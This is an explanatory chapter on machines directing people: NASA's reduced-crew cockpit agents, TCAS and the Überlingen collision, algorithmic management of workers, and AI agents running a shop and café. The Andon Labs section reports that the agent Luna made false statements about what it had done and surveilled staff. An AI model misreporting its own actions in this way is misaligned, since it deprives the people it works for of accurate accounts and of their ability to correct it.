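Replacing a first officer is a much larger task than avoiding one hazard. NASA has studied how airliners might fly with a single pilot on shorter routes, or with two on long flights while one rests. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Shively, Brandt and colleagues, describes the plan, in which the pilot on board would be the captain. An onboard agent would take on much of the pilot monitoring's work, such as helping with checklists and checking what the pilot enters. A dispatcher on the ground would follow many flights at once, and in a serious emergency a ground pilot would help just one aircraft.

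In one imagined flight, the automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the captain and the dispatcher. The captain asks for a diagnosis, and the agent reports a leak in the left tank. The captain has the agent manage the fuel, then tells the dispatcher the flight must divert. The dispatcher's software plans a route, which the captain inspects and accepts. The agent arranges the change with air traffic control, but it carries out the new plan only when the captain says so.

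NASA's researchers wanted to make such an agent a crew member through "working agreements". These state in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, the agent might follow a route by itself but, if it detects a hazard, have to ask the pilot before continuing. An agreement could also stop it from suggesting a new route every time the wind shifts. Mara could use one to state which river levels justify a recall and who may cancel it.

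Information would also have to flow both ways. If a passenger falls ill, the pilot may know which airport is near a good hospital, and needs a way to tell the agent. The agent should be able to explain its suggestions, say how confident it is and assess the pilot's own ideas. Fear wouldn't keep it from contradicting a captain, but the captain might ignore it. Shively and colleagues ask what an agent could use in place of a first officer's touch on the shoulder, and leave the question for further research.

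They expect the pilot to remain in command for the foreseeable future, unless the pilot is incapacitated or dangerous. In another imagined case, a pilot approaching Washington turns off the autopilot and heads for the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The agent warns the pilot, who doesn't respond, so it locks the pilot out and corrects the course. The dispatcher can return control to the pilot.

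The researchers' diagram of this case looked much like the others, although the agent was now supervising the captain. They concluded that such diagrams may need to show authority explicitly. The levels of automation do not show it explicitly either.

The lockout could stop a pilot from deliberately crashing an airliner, as a Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015. But the trigger would have to distinguish a dangerous turn from a justified one within seconds, and a mistake could leave a sane pilot unable to save the aircraft. These flights were paper exercises, so they can't show how often an agent would make that distinction correctly.

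The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined a more modest proposal, in which two pilots would handle take-off and landing but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. It also studied flights with only one pilot on board. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that either arrangement is as safe as two pilots flying together.

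AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main dangers of flying with one pilot as the pilot collapsing, becoming tired or falling asleep, and having nobody to check their work. Its headline goes further than the finding. EASA found that evidence was missing to show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, which does not prove that it must be less safe. But a regulator has good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard.

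AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants before it reconsiders single-pilot flight, including systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, doubts that technology can ever make up for the missing pilot. Its members have jobs to protect, but the dangers it lists largely match those EASA found.

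Testing could justify Auto GCAS's authority because the system performs one manoeuvre against one hazard. A second pilot also has to notice problems that nobody listed in advance, such as a captain who has stopped thinking about fuel, and this is much harder to test. As of late 2026, EASA's 2025 conclusion stands, and large airliners in Europe still need two pilots at the controls.

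## Air traffic control: when a machine's order contradicts a controller's

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots where to fly, and pilots normally have to obey. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that can order the pilots to climb or descend. If its order contradicts the controller's, the pilots must follow the system. This is the clearest established case of a machine commanding people. International rules did not plainly rank the system's order above the controller's until after a collision that killed 71 people.

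### How two aircraft coordinate

The system is TCAS, short for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, and it works without any help from the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height. TCAS works out an aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and its direction with a special antenna. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, describes how the system works. When two equipped aircraft at cruising height are on a collision course, the steps are as follows:

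1. Each computer recalculates every second how soon the aircraft will be at their closest.
2. About 48 seconds before that point, both crews hear "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft, but must not manoeuvre on this warning alone.
3. About 35 seconds before it, the computers issue resolution advisories, which are instructions to fly a vertical manoeuvre. They exchange messages so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. If both computers first pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address switches.
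4. The pilots hear the order, and coloured arcs on an instrument show which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. They have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre, and typically need to reach 1,500 feet per minute.
5. The computers can strengthen, weaken or reverse the order as the aircraft move. When the danger has passed, the crews hear "clear of conflict" and return to the controller's instructions.

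TCAS advisories go directly to the pilots, not through the controller. In 2002, controllers learned of an advisory only when a pilot radioed them, and a pilot's first job is to fly the manoeuvre. Aircraft can now send their advisories to radar stations automatically, but not every control centre shows them to its controllers, and the radar adds a delay of several seconds. A controller may therefore tell a crew to descend without knowing that TCAS has just told them to climb.

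### The collision at Überlingen

A machine's order contradicted a controller's late in the evening of 1 July 2002 over Überlingen, a town in southern Germany. A Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154M was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and controllers in Zurich managed the airspace.

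Only one controller was working, because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had shut off the main telephone lines and disabled the visual alert that warns controllers of conflicts. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen from a second workstation on a different radio frequency. He tried seven times to phone the airport on a faulty backup line.

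The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50 UTC (23:29:50 local time). Twenty-one seconds later, the Tupolev's crew reported to Zurich that they were at the same height, but the controller didn't notice the conflict. At 21:33:24, an alarm alerted controllers in Karlsruhe, who tried eleven times to phone Zurich and never got through. Zurich had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend if the aircraft were to stay properly separated, but the controller gave the instruction a minute after that.

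| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev starts down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller is dealing with the Airbus and doesn't hear |
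| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller "is guiding us down". The copilot spoke up again at the second order, and nobody responded. As on United Flight 173, somebody on board had noticed the vital information but left the decision to the captain.

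The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. By the time they heard the order to climb, they had already begun to descend, and the controller's second instruction seemed to confirm the descent. They could also see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height in the dark. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

TCAS could reverse its orders only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so it never reversed them. In simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, the aircraft passed safely when both crews followed their first orders. An improved reversal rule that engineers had developed before the accident would also have separated them if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it. Europe now requires a version of TCAS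 with better reversal logic.

### An earlier warning from Japan

On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in much the same way. A controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but mistakenly told a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board. TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. According to EUROCONTROL (2022), the 747's captain kept descending because he believed the controller had considered all the traffic, including the DC-10. The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

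Fullbrook (2002), in FlightGlobal, puts the gap between the two aircraft at 10 metres and credits the DC-10's pilot with averting a collision. Other estimates of the gap are larger. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, instead credits the 747's crew, whose avoiding action caused 100 injuries on board.

The captain's reasoning was sensible, since a controller normally knows more than a pilot about the surrounding traffic. But this controller had made a mistake and did not know what instruction TCAS had given the other crew.

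Investigators reported in June 2001 that communication mix-ups and a manoeuvre against the system's orders had caused the incident. They recommended a study of how pilots react to collision warnings, according to The Japan Times (2001). The problem was therefore known a year before the Überlingen collision, but the international rules did not change.

### Rules that pointed both ways

The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. But it described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order in a document that was mostly technical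 specifications. ICAO's procedures for pilots left captains free to use their "best judgement and full authority".

The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with it in a simulator, and Russia did not require the system on domestic flights. The BFU named the Tupolev's descent against the advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes of the accident. It listed the unclear rules and the staffing in Zurich as underlying causes.

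Fullbrook reports that after the collision, Japanese investigators asked for international rules that put TCAS above the controller. The BFU made the same recommendation in October 2002. ICAO now gives TCAS priority, as pilots trained in the United States had done all along, according to Code7700, a pilot's website.

European rules require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. Pilots must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. The controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

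### Why the ranking works

A controller usually has much more information than TCAS about where each aircraft is going, but in the last half-minute before a collision, TCAS has more current information. The radar display in Zurich updated every 12 seconds, so the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended about 400 feet. TCAS also coordinates its orders with the other aircraft, and a controller who doesn't know about those orders can't coordinate instructions with them.

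A simple calculation shows why coordination makes it so important for everyone to follow the same rule. Suppose that each crew independently follows TCAS with probability p and otherwise flies the opposite way. The aircraft separate if both crews follow TCAS or if both defy it, so the probability that they separate is

p² + (1 − p)²

Two crews on a collision course will separate if both follow TCAS or, in theory, if both do the opposite. The danger arises when one crew follows it and the other does the opposite, as happened at Überlingen and in Japan. If each crew independently follows TCAS with probability p, the chance that they separate is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 if every crew complies, 0.82 if 90 percent do, and 0.5 if half do. The formula exaggerates the danger, because real crews who fail to comply more often respond too weakly than fly the wrong way, but it shows why a pilot's private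 judgement can be harmful even when it is reasonable.

Coordination between aircraft can't be the only reason for pilots to follow the machine's order, because often only one aircraft gets an order. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,084 encounters in European airspace, and in 912 of them only one aircraft received an advisory. But pilots couldn't use a rule that applied only to coordinated orders, because they can't be sure what the other crew has heard.

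The machine's authority is also narrow and brief. TCAS can only tell pilots how fast to climb or descend, not where to fly. In the European data, orders to climb lasted 13 seconds on average and orders to descend 16 seconds. The controller's authority resumes afterwards.

Even before 2002, ICAO's procedures said that controllers stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft from others once it left its assigned path to follow an advisory. This protects controllers from having to answer for a manoeuvre they have no authority to change. At Überlingen, however, the controller didn't know that the rule had begun to apply.

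Mara could give the agent's recalls similar priority. A recall would override her own order to go on, but only until the river fell, and the agent would notify her immediately. The case for this would be weaker than in aviation if Jonas were alone at the ford, because nobody else would have to coordinate their movements with his. It would be stronger if two quad bikes were approaching each other on a narrow track and the agent told one to pull left and the other to stop.

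### When pilots may depart from an advisory

Pilots may refuse a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, such as when a climb could make a slow aircraft stall. Warnings about the ground, a stall or wind shear (a sudden change in wind) take priority over TCAS advisories.

TCAS also withholds orders that could be dangerous near the ground. According to the Tupolev's manual, it would not order a faster descent below 1,450 feet, or any vertical manoeuvre below a somewhat lower height.

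Older rules allowed another exception. US guidance from 2001, which the BFU quotes, let pilots disregard an advisory if they could definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Pilots who did so took responsibility for the outcome. German guidance allowed something similar but warned that even then pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

The Tupolev's crew saw the right aircraft and still misjudged where it was going, which shows how risky it is to rely on sight. The BFU accepted in principle that the captain should have the final decision, but argued that a pilot has "no better basis" for it than TCAS. This argument is convincing about the position of another aircraft at night, but less convincing about the pilot's own aircraft, since TCAS may not account for an engine failure. The exceptions preserve the captain's authority where the captain is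 likely to have better information than TCAS.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots do not follow every advisory, even though the rules are clear. Michalski and Drozdowski analysed a year of radar recordings and found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not judge 144 of these because the messages from the aircraft did not include the speed limits that TCAS had set.

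They assessed the rest in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The second, which they applied to 894 advisories, also allowed for the time the pilot needs to react and the aircraft needs to change vertical speed.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
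| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The international pilots' and controllers' federations responded with an appeal, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, which quotes the strict figures and calls the trend alarming. But the 34 percent is a poor measure of disobedience. Most of the advisories told pilots to level off, and the strict method counted an aircraft as flying the opposite way if it was still climbing or descending after eight seconds, even if the pilot had begun to slow the climb or descent.

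The strict method can fail a pilot who does exactly what the standard requires. A pilot in level flight has five seconds to react to an order to descend. Reaching 1,500 feet per minute at the standard acceleration takes another 3.1 seconds, for a total of 8.1 seconds.

Even by the fairer method, pilots properly followed only 30 percent of orders to climb and 34 percent of orders to descend. They did worst when flying level, as both crews had been before Überlingen. In 24 of the 38 cases of level flight, the radar showed no clear response. The sample is small, but it suggests that pilots may be especially slow to leave a steady cruise.

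The problem persisted even when pilots had more time to respond. By the strict method, they correctly followed only 6 of the 42 climb orders that lasted at least 16 seconds. This figure may overstate the problem, because a prompt response can end a conflict sooner and so keep the order out of this group.

Other studies produced different figures, partly because they measured compliance differently. An earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights found that about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct action after a warning and 36 percent after a follow-up alarm, according to Fortune (2015). None of these incidents led to an accident. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration on average but complied fully in only 68 percent of test runs, so a short lapse can make a pilot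 who mostly complied count as non-compliant.

The lapses do seem to matter. Among the closest encounters in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, aircraft that followed an order to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for those that went the opposite way, though these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and would reduce it further if more pilots followed its orders.

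### Why pilots don't comply

Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots failed to follow many advisories at high altitude as well as at low altitude. Because it is harder to see the other aircraft in time at high altitude, this casts doubt on the explanation, which many people in aviation believe, that pilots ignore low-altitude advisories because they can see the other aircraft. The study did not examine pilots' reasons.

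Pilots may respond late to some TCAS orders because they already plan to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned height of 30,000 feet, and another is flying at 31,000. TCAS has no data on the first aircraft's assigned height, so it may order the crew to level off early. They may think the order is unnecessary and carry on to 30,000. They will usually be right, but the habit is dangerous if they have misheard the controller or set the wrong height.

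Lack of practice may also contribute to non-compliance. In SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 percent of pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered some of the rarer and harder manoeuvres only about 30 percent of the time. Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

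Unclear wording caused some mistakes too. An older version of TCAS told pilots to "adjust vertical speed". Pilots had to work out from the display whether to speed up or slow down, and some chose wrongly. The current version says "level off". The agent should likewise tell Jonas to "stop before the ford" rather than to "adjust your route".

Sometimes a pilot gets no order from TCAS because it is out of service. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that 122 flights crossed core European airspace in this condition on an average day. Another aircraft's TCAS may still help it avoid these flights, but it cannot coordinate a manoeuvre with them.

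### Letting the autopilot obey

In the braking example, ordering a driver to brake was never the best choice if the driver couldn't tell right orders from wrong ones. If pilots have no better information about the other aircraft than TCAS does, the same reasoning favours letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

According to 50skyshades, the Airbus A380 and A350 can enter the required climb or descent without any action by the pilots, partly because Airbus worried that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot if they know the manoeuvre would be dangerous.

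Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace by slowing an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned height. This makes TCAS less likely to register a normal levelling-off as a collision course. Like the fighter engineers' nuisance budget, the function should make pilots more willing to accept the remaining advisories.

In Pritchett and Fleming's study, automation increased full compliance overall, but pilots' compliance fell sharply in "crossing climbs", in which an aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Engineers therefore need to test each type of manoeuvre separately.

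### Software that does the controller's routine work

TCAS gives orders only when the normal system for keeping aircraft apart has failed. Two European projects aim to automate part of that normal system by having software work out clearances, a controller's permissions to fly a particular route or height.

EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht manages high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. Its ARGOS project is meant to prepare clearances for routine flights and, at first, propose them to the controller. In more automated modes, the software would send clearances directly to the cockpit by data link while a controller supervises.

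In the UK, the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter began Project Bluebird in 2021. They built a digital twin, a computer model of part of the country's airspace, and trained AI agents to direct traffic in it. The plan includes shadow trials, in which the agents would respond to live traffic but their instructions would not reach any aircraft. These plans and simulations are not evidence that either system was controlling live traffic by itself in 2026.

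A controller's ability to refuse a machine's clearance depends on the mode in which the system runs. If ARGOS only proposes a clearance, it isn't sent until the controller approves it, as at level five of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If ARGOS sends the clearance automatically, the controller has to notice a mistake and issue a new instruction before the pilots have followed the wrong one too far. In a Bluebird shadow trial, the controller would have nothing to refuse, because pilots would receive only the human's instructions.

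Pilots can also veto a data-link clearance by answering "unable", for example if the aircraft is too heavy to climb to the new height. But they may not be able to see that a clearance conflicts with another flight, so their veto can't replace the controller's.

A controller who supervises automatic clearances may also lose track of the traffic, as the Lego builders lost track of their team's work when the robot assigned the jobs. The controller might then have less than a minute to catch up before correcting the software.

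Pilots would still have to follow TCAS over a clearance that came from software. An automated controller could follow the rule better than the human controller in Zurich did, if it received each advisory directly from the aircraft and immediately stopped sending contrary instructions. However, its designers would need to keep TCAS independent of it. At Überlingen, Zurich's conflict alert and telephones had failed, but TCAS depended on neither and gave both crews correct orders.

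## Workplaces where software directs people

In warehouses, in trucks and on delivery apps, software directs people all day, whereas pilots follow a TCAS order for about 15 seconds and then return to the controller's instructions. Using software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work is called algorithmic management. *Is the algorithm your boss?* (MindLounge, 2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in Europe, Japan and the United States by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The results, published in 2025, show that 90 percent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

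Those figures include programs that only help draw up rotas, which means far fewer people take minute-by-minute orders from software. Even so, more than a quarter of the managers saw unclear accountability for the software's bad decisions as a problem.

### What the software assigns and measures

The table shows typical arrangements. Companies differ, especially in how they treat people who refuse.

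| | Warehouse | Trucking | Delivery and ride apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software assigns | The next item and its shelf | Loads and routes | Offers of trips, with a price |
| What it measures | Items per hour, gaps between scans, errors | Driving hours, speed, hard braking | Acceptances, cancellations, customer ratings |
| If the worker declines | Coaching, a warning or dismissal | Worse loads or discipline | Fewer offers or a suspended account |
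| Who can reverse a decision | A supervisor or the personnel office | A dispatcher, within the legal limits on hours | Support staff, if the worker can reach them |

A warehouse picker has the least room to refuse. The scanner shows one item at a time, and when the picker scans it, the next appears. A picker can slow down or skip an item, but either one shows up in the figures.

In American trucking, the company's dispatch program assigns drivers their loads and destinations. A separate device, which federal law requires in most long-distance trucks, records driving time from the engine. A driver may generally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window after ten hours off. The device doesn't stop the truck when a driver breaks these limits, but it records the violation. The company can propose corrections to the log, but the driver has to approve them. The software therefore sometimes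 protects a worker from a human order, because a driver can point to the log and refuse when a dispatcher demands one more delivery.

Apps can steer people without giving them orders. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who can choose their hours but gradually stop getting invitations from clients. Search rankings and ratings determine which freelancers clients see. These freelancers have no order to refuse and often no decision to appeal.

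### Who stands behind the order

Pickers follow a scanner's orders because their employer may punish them if they don't. The scanner can't dismiss anyone, so the authority behind its orders normally belongs to the employer.

One way to test whether the software has any authority of its own is to see what happens when no manager acts. If a slow picker then suffers no penalty, the software has only advised the managers, and their power to punish gives the order its force. If the software issues a warning unless a manager stops it, the company has delegated some of its authority to the software.

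By this test, Amazon had delegated some authority at a warehouse in Baltimore. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for the company told US labour officials that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system. This arrangement resembles level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts unless a person stops it in time.

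A company remains responsible when it delegates the direction of workers to software. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), presumes that a person is an employee when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. Those facts include the platform's use of automated monitoring and decision systems, so a platform can't avoid an employer's duties by arguing that software directed the work.

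### Output, injuries and pay

The best evidence on output comes from a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half of the pickers there to get their lists of products from a machine and half from a person (*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*). Over 15 days, the pickers who got their lists from the machine worked about 16 to 18 percent faster and thought the assignment was fairer.

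The same rule produced both groups' lists, so better planning can't explain the difference between the groups, though it could when a robot assigned jobs to the Lego builders. Workers may suspect a person of giving the easy lists to friends. But the machine in this experiment only handed out lists, and did not time workers' breaks or threaten to dismiss them.

Workers also sometimes improve on the software by disobeying it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied Alibaba packers who used bigger boxes than the software prescribed. The researchers trained a program to predict when packers would do this and to prescribe a bigger box from the start. In a randomised trial on these orders, the change cut the share that packers moved to a still bigger box from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and reduced packing time by 4.5 percent. The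 packers knew that a tight box takes longer to fill, which the original software had not taken into account.

The evidence on injuries is weaker. In December 2024, the staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. This comparison can't separate the effect of software from that of heavier goods, more robots or more thorough reporting. The committee also described an internal Amazon study that linked the pace of work to injuries. That study is more direct evidence, but Amazon said a later analysis had found its conclusions wrong.

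*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined what happened in trucking when the devices that log drivers' hours became compulsory. It compared small companies, most of which had to install the devices, with large ones, most of which already had them. Drivers at the small companies broke the limits on hours less often, but they did not have fewer crashes, and inspectors caught them speeding and driving unsafely more often. Some of the danger shifted to behaviour the software didn't measure, probably because drivers hurried to finish before their hours ran out.

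Software that sets pay can also leave workers worse off without making them quit. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, the company's median share of fares rose from 25 to 29 percent, and drivers' hourly earnings fell. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. But the result resembles the Minecraft experiment described earlier, in which an AI manager cut people's wages without reducing their motivation.

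Some measurements also penalise people for things they can't change. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

Workers' experiences of algorithmic management are not all bad. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, cites research in which monitoring made women who work through apps feel safer. It also cites Kusk and Bossen's account of "lenient algorithmic management", in which the tools don't target each person's productivity or report on employees as they work. Warehouses more often judge people by preset productivity targets, so much of the harm may come from what employers choose to measure.

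### Why obedience shows so little

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). These apps and the warehouses, which the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke take as a model for future armies, show that very large numbers of people can work under a machine's direction for years, but they are much weaker evidence that people accept the machine's authority.

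A worker who cares only about the consequences will follow an order whenever

burden of following it < chance of a penalty for refusing × cost of the penalty

Suppose, with invented figures, that a courier thinks refusing a trip carries a 10 percent chance of a suspension that would cost her €500. She will accept any trip that leaves her less than €50 worse off. If the company doubles the length of its suspensions, she will accept worse trips, although her opinion of the app has not improved.

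A penalty is serious for many workers because they have few other jobs to go to. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* cites a study by Briken and Taylor that connects warehouse conditions to a shortage of jobs, the use of temporary work agencies, and the threat of losing state benefits. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that many people who work through apps earn less than the minimum wage and can lose their income overnight if the app deactivates their account.

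Mara could therefore learn little about her own team from a warehouse where everyone follows the scanner's instructions. If Jonas is a volunteer, he can go home, and a search team that relied on penalties would soon lose its members. Barnard's zone of indifference would be a better guide, because she needs to know which orders people follow when they can refuse without penalty. The Alibaba packers are a closer example, since they could choose another box.

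### Shops run by an AI agent

The software in most warehouses and apps follows fixed rules or narrow predictions. In 2026, the AI safety start-up Andon Labs put agents based on language models in charge of two small businesses with human staff.

The first was Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. Luna supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes the human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

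Luna's mistakes affected people as well as stock. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large, unnecessary orders and problems with employees' schedules. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop, watched the employees, and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

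In August 2026, news outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* calls this the first known case of its kind. Luna recommended the dismissal, but people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until the lab asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

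The worker would probably have kept the job if nobody at the lab had acted, so Luna was only an adviser and had no authority to dismiss. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. That is some reassurance for people who fear AI managers will be ruthless, but a manager who forgets the rules can also be unfair to staff who follow them.

Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection, and the lab says no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. These protections make the experiment more ethical but less informative about how staff would respond to an agent that could cut off their income. Ynet reports that some workers still described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting".

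The second business is a café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026 and is managed by an agent called Mona. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona hired the staff, arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with suppliers. Mona gives the baristas instructions in Slack messages.

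Mona was much worse at running the café day to day. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, which made Mona forget what it had already ordered.

The staff corrected Mona's mistakes where they could. Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026), recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and named it the "Hall of Shame".

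By mid-May, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though any café is expensive to set up. It was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

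Two shops can't establish how good AI managers are without human-managed shops for comparison, and newer models may do better than the ones Andon Labs used. The egg incident shows why it helps if the people under an agent can object. The baristas could see the kitchen that Mona couldn't, just as Jonas can see the ford. They also had time to argue, and a wrong order wasted only some groceries.

Forgetting would be more dangerous on the hillside. If Mara closed the ford at noon and the agent had lost track of that by four, it might confidently send Jonas there. The team should therefore keep such decisions in a record that the agent has to check before it gives an order.

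### Europe's rules for platforms

The European Union's directive covers people who work through digital platforms, and most of its rules on algorithmic management also protect the self-employed. Platforms may use software to assign work, but they must explain what their systems take into account, keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, and give workers a way to contest decisions.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems. These overseers need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing their job. Without that protection, an overseer who often disagreed with the software might soon be dismissed.

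Workers may ask for an explanation of any decision that such a system makes or supports, and the platform must give them a human contact to discuss it with. If the platform suspends them or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. They may then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. These rules on explanation and review do not cover self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation.

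The value of a rule that a human must decide depends on how much attention that person gives each case. Someone who must decide 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers had been little more than symbolic. The directive protects the overseers better than a bare requirement for human involvement would, but it sets no minimum time or evidence for each decision.

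It also bars platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health, though this rule covers only those whom the law treats as employees. If an app sets a delivery time that these workers can meet only by riding through red lights, the rule is more useful to them than a review two weeks later.

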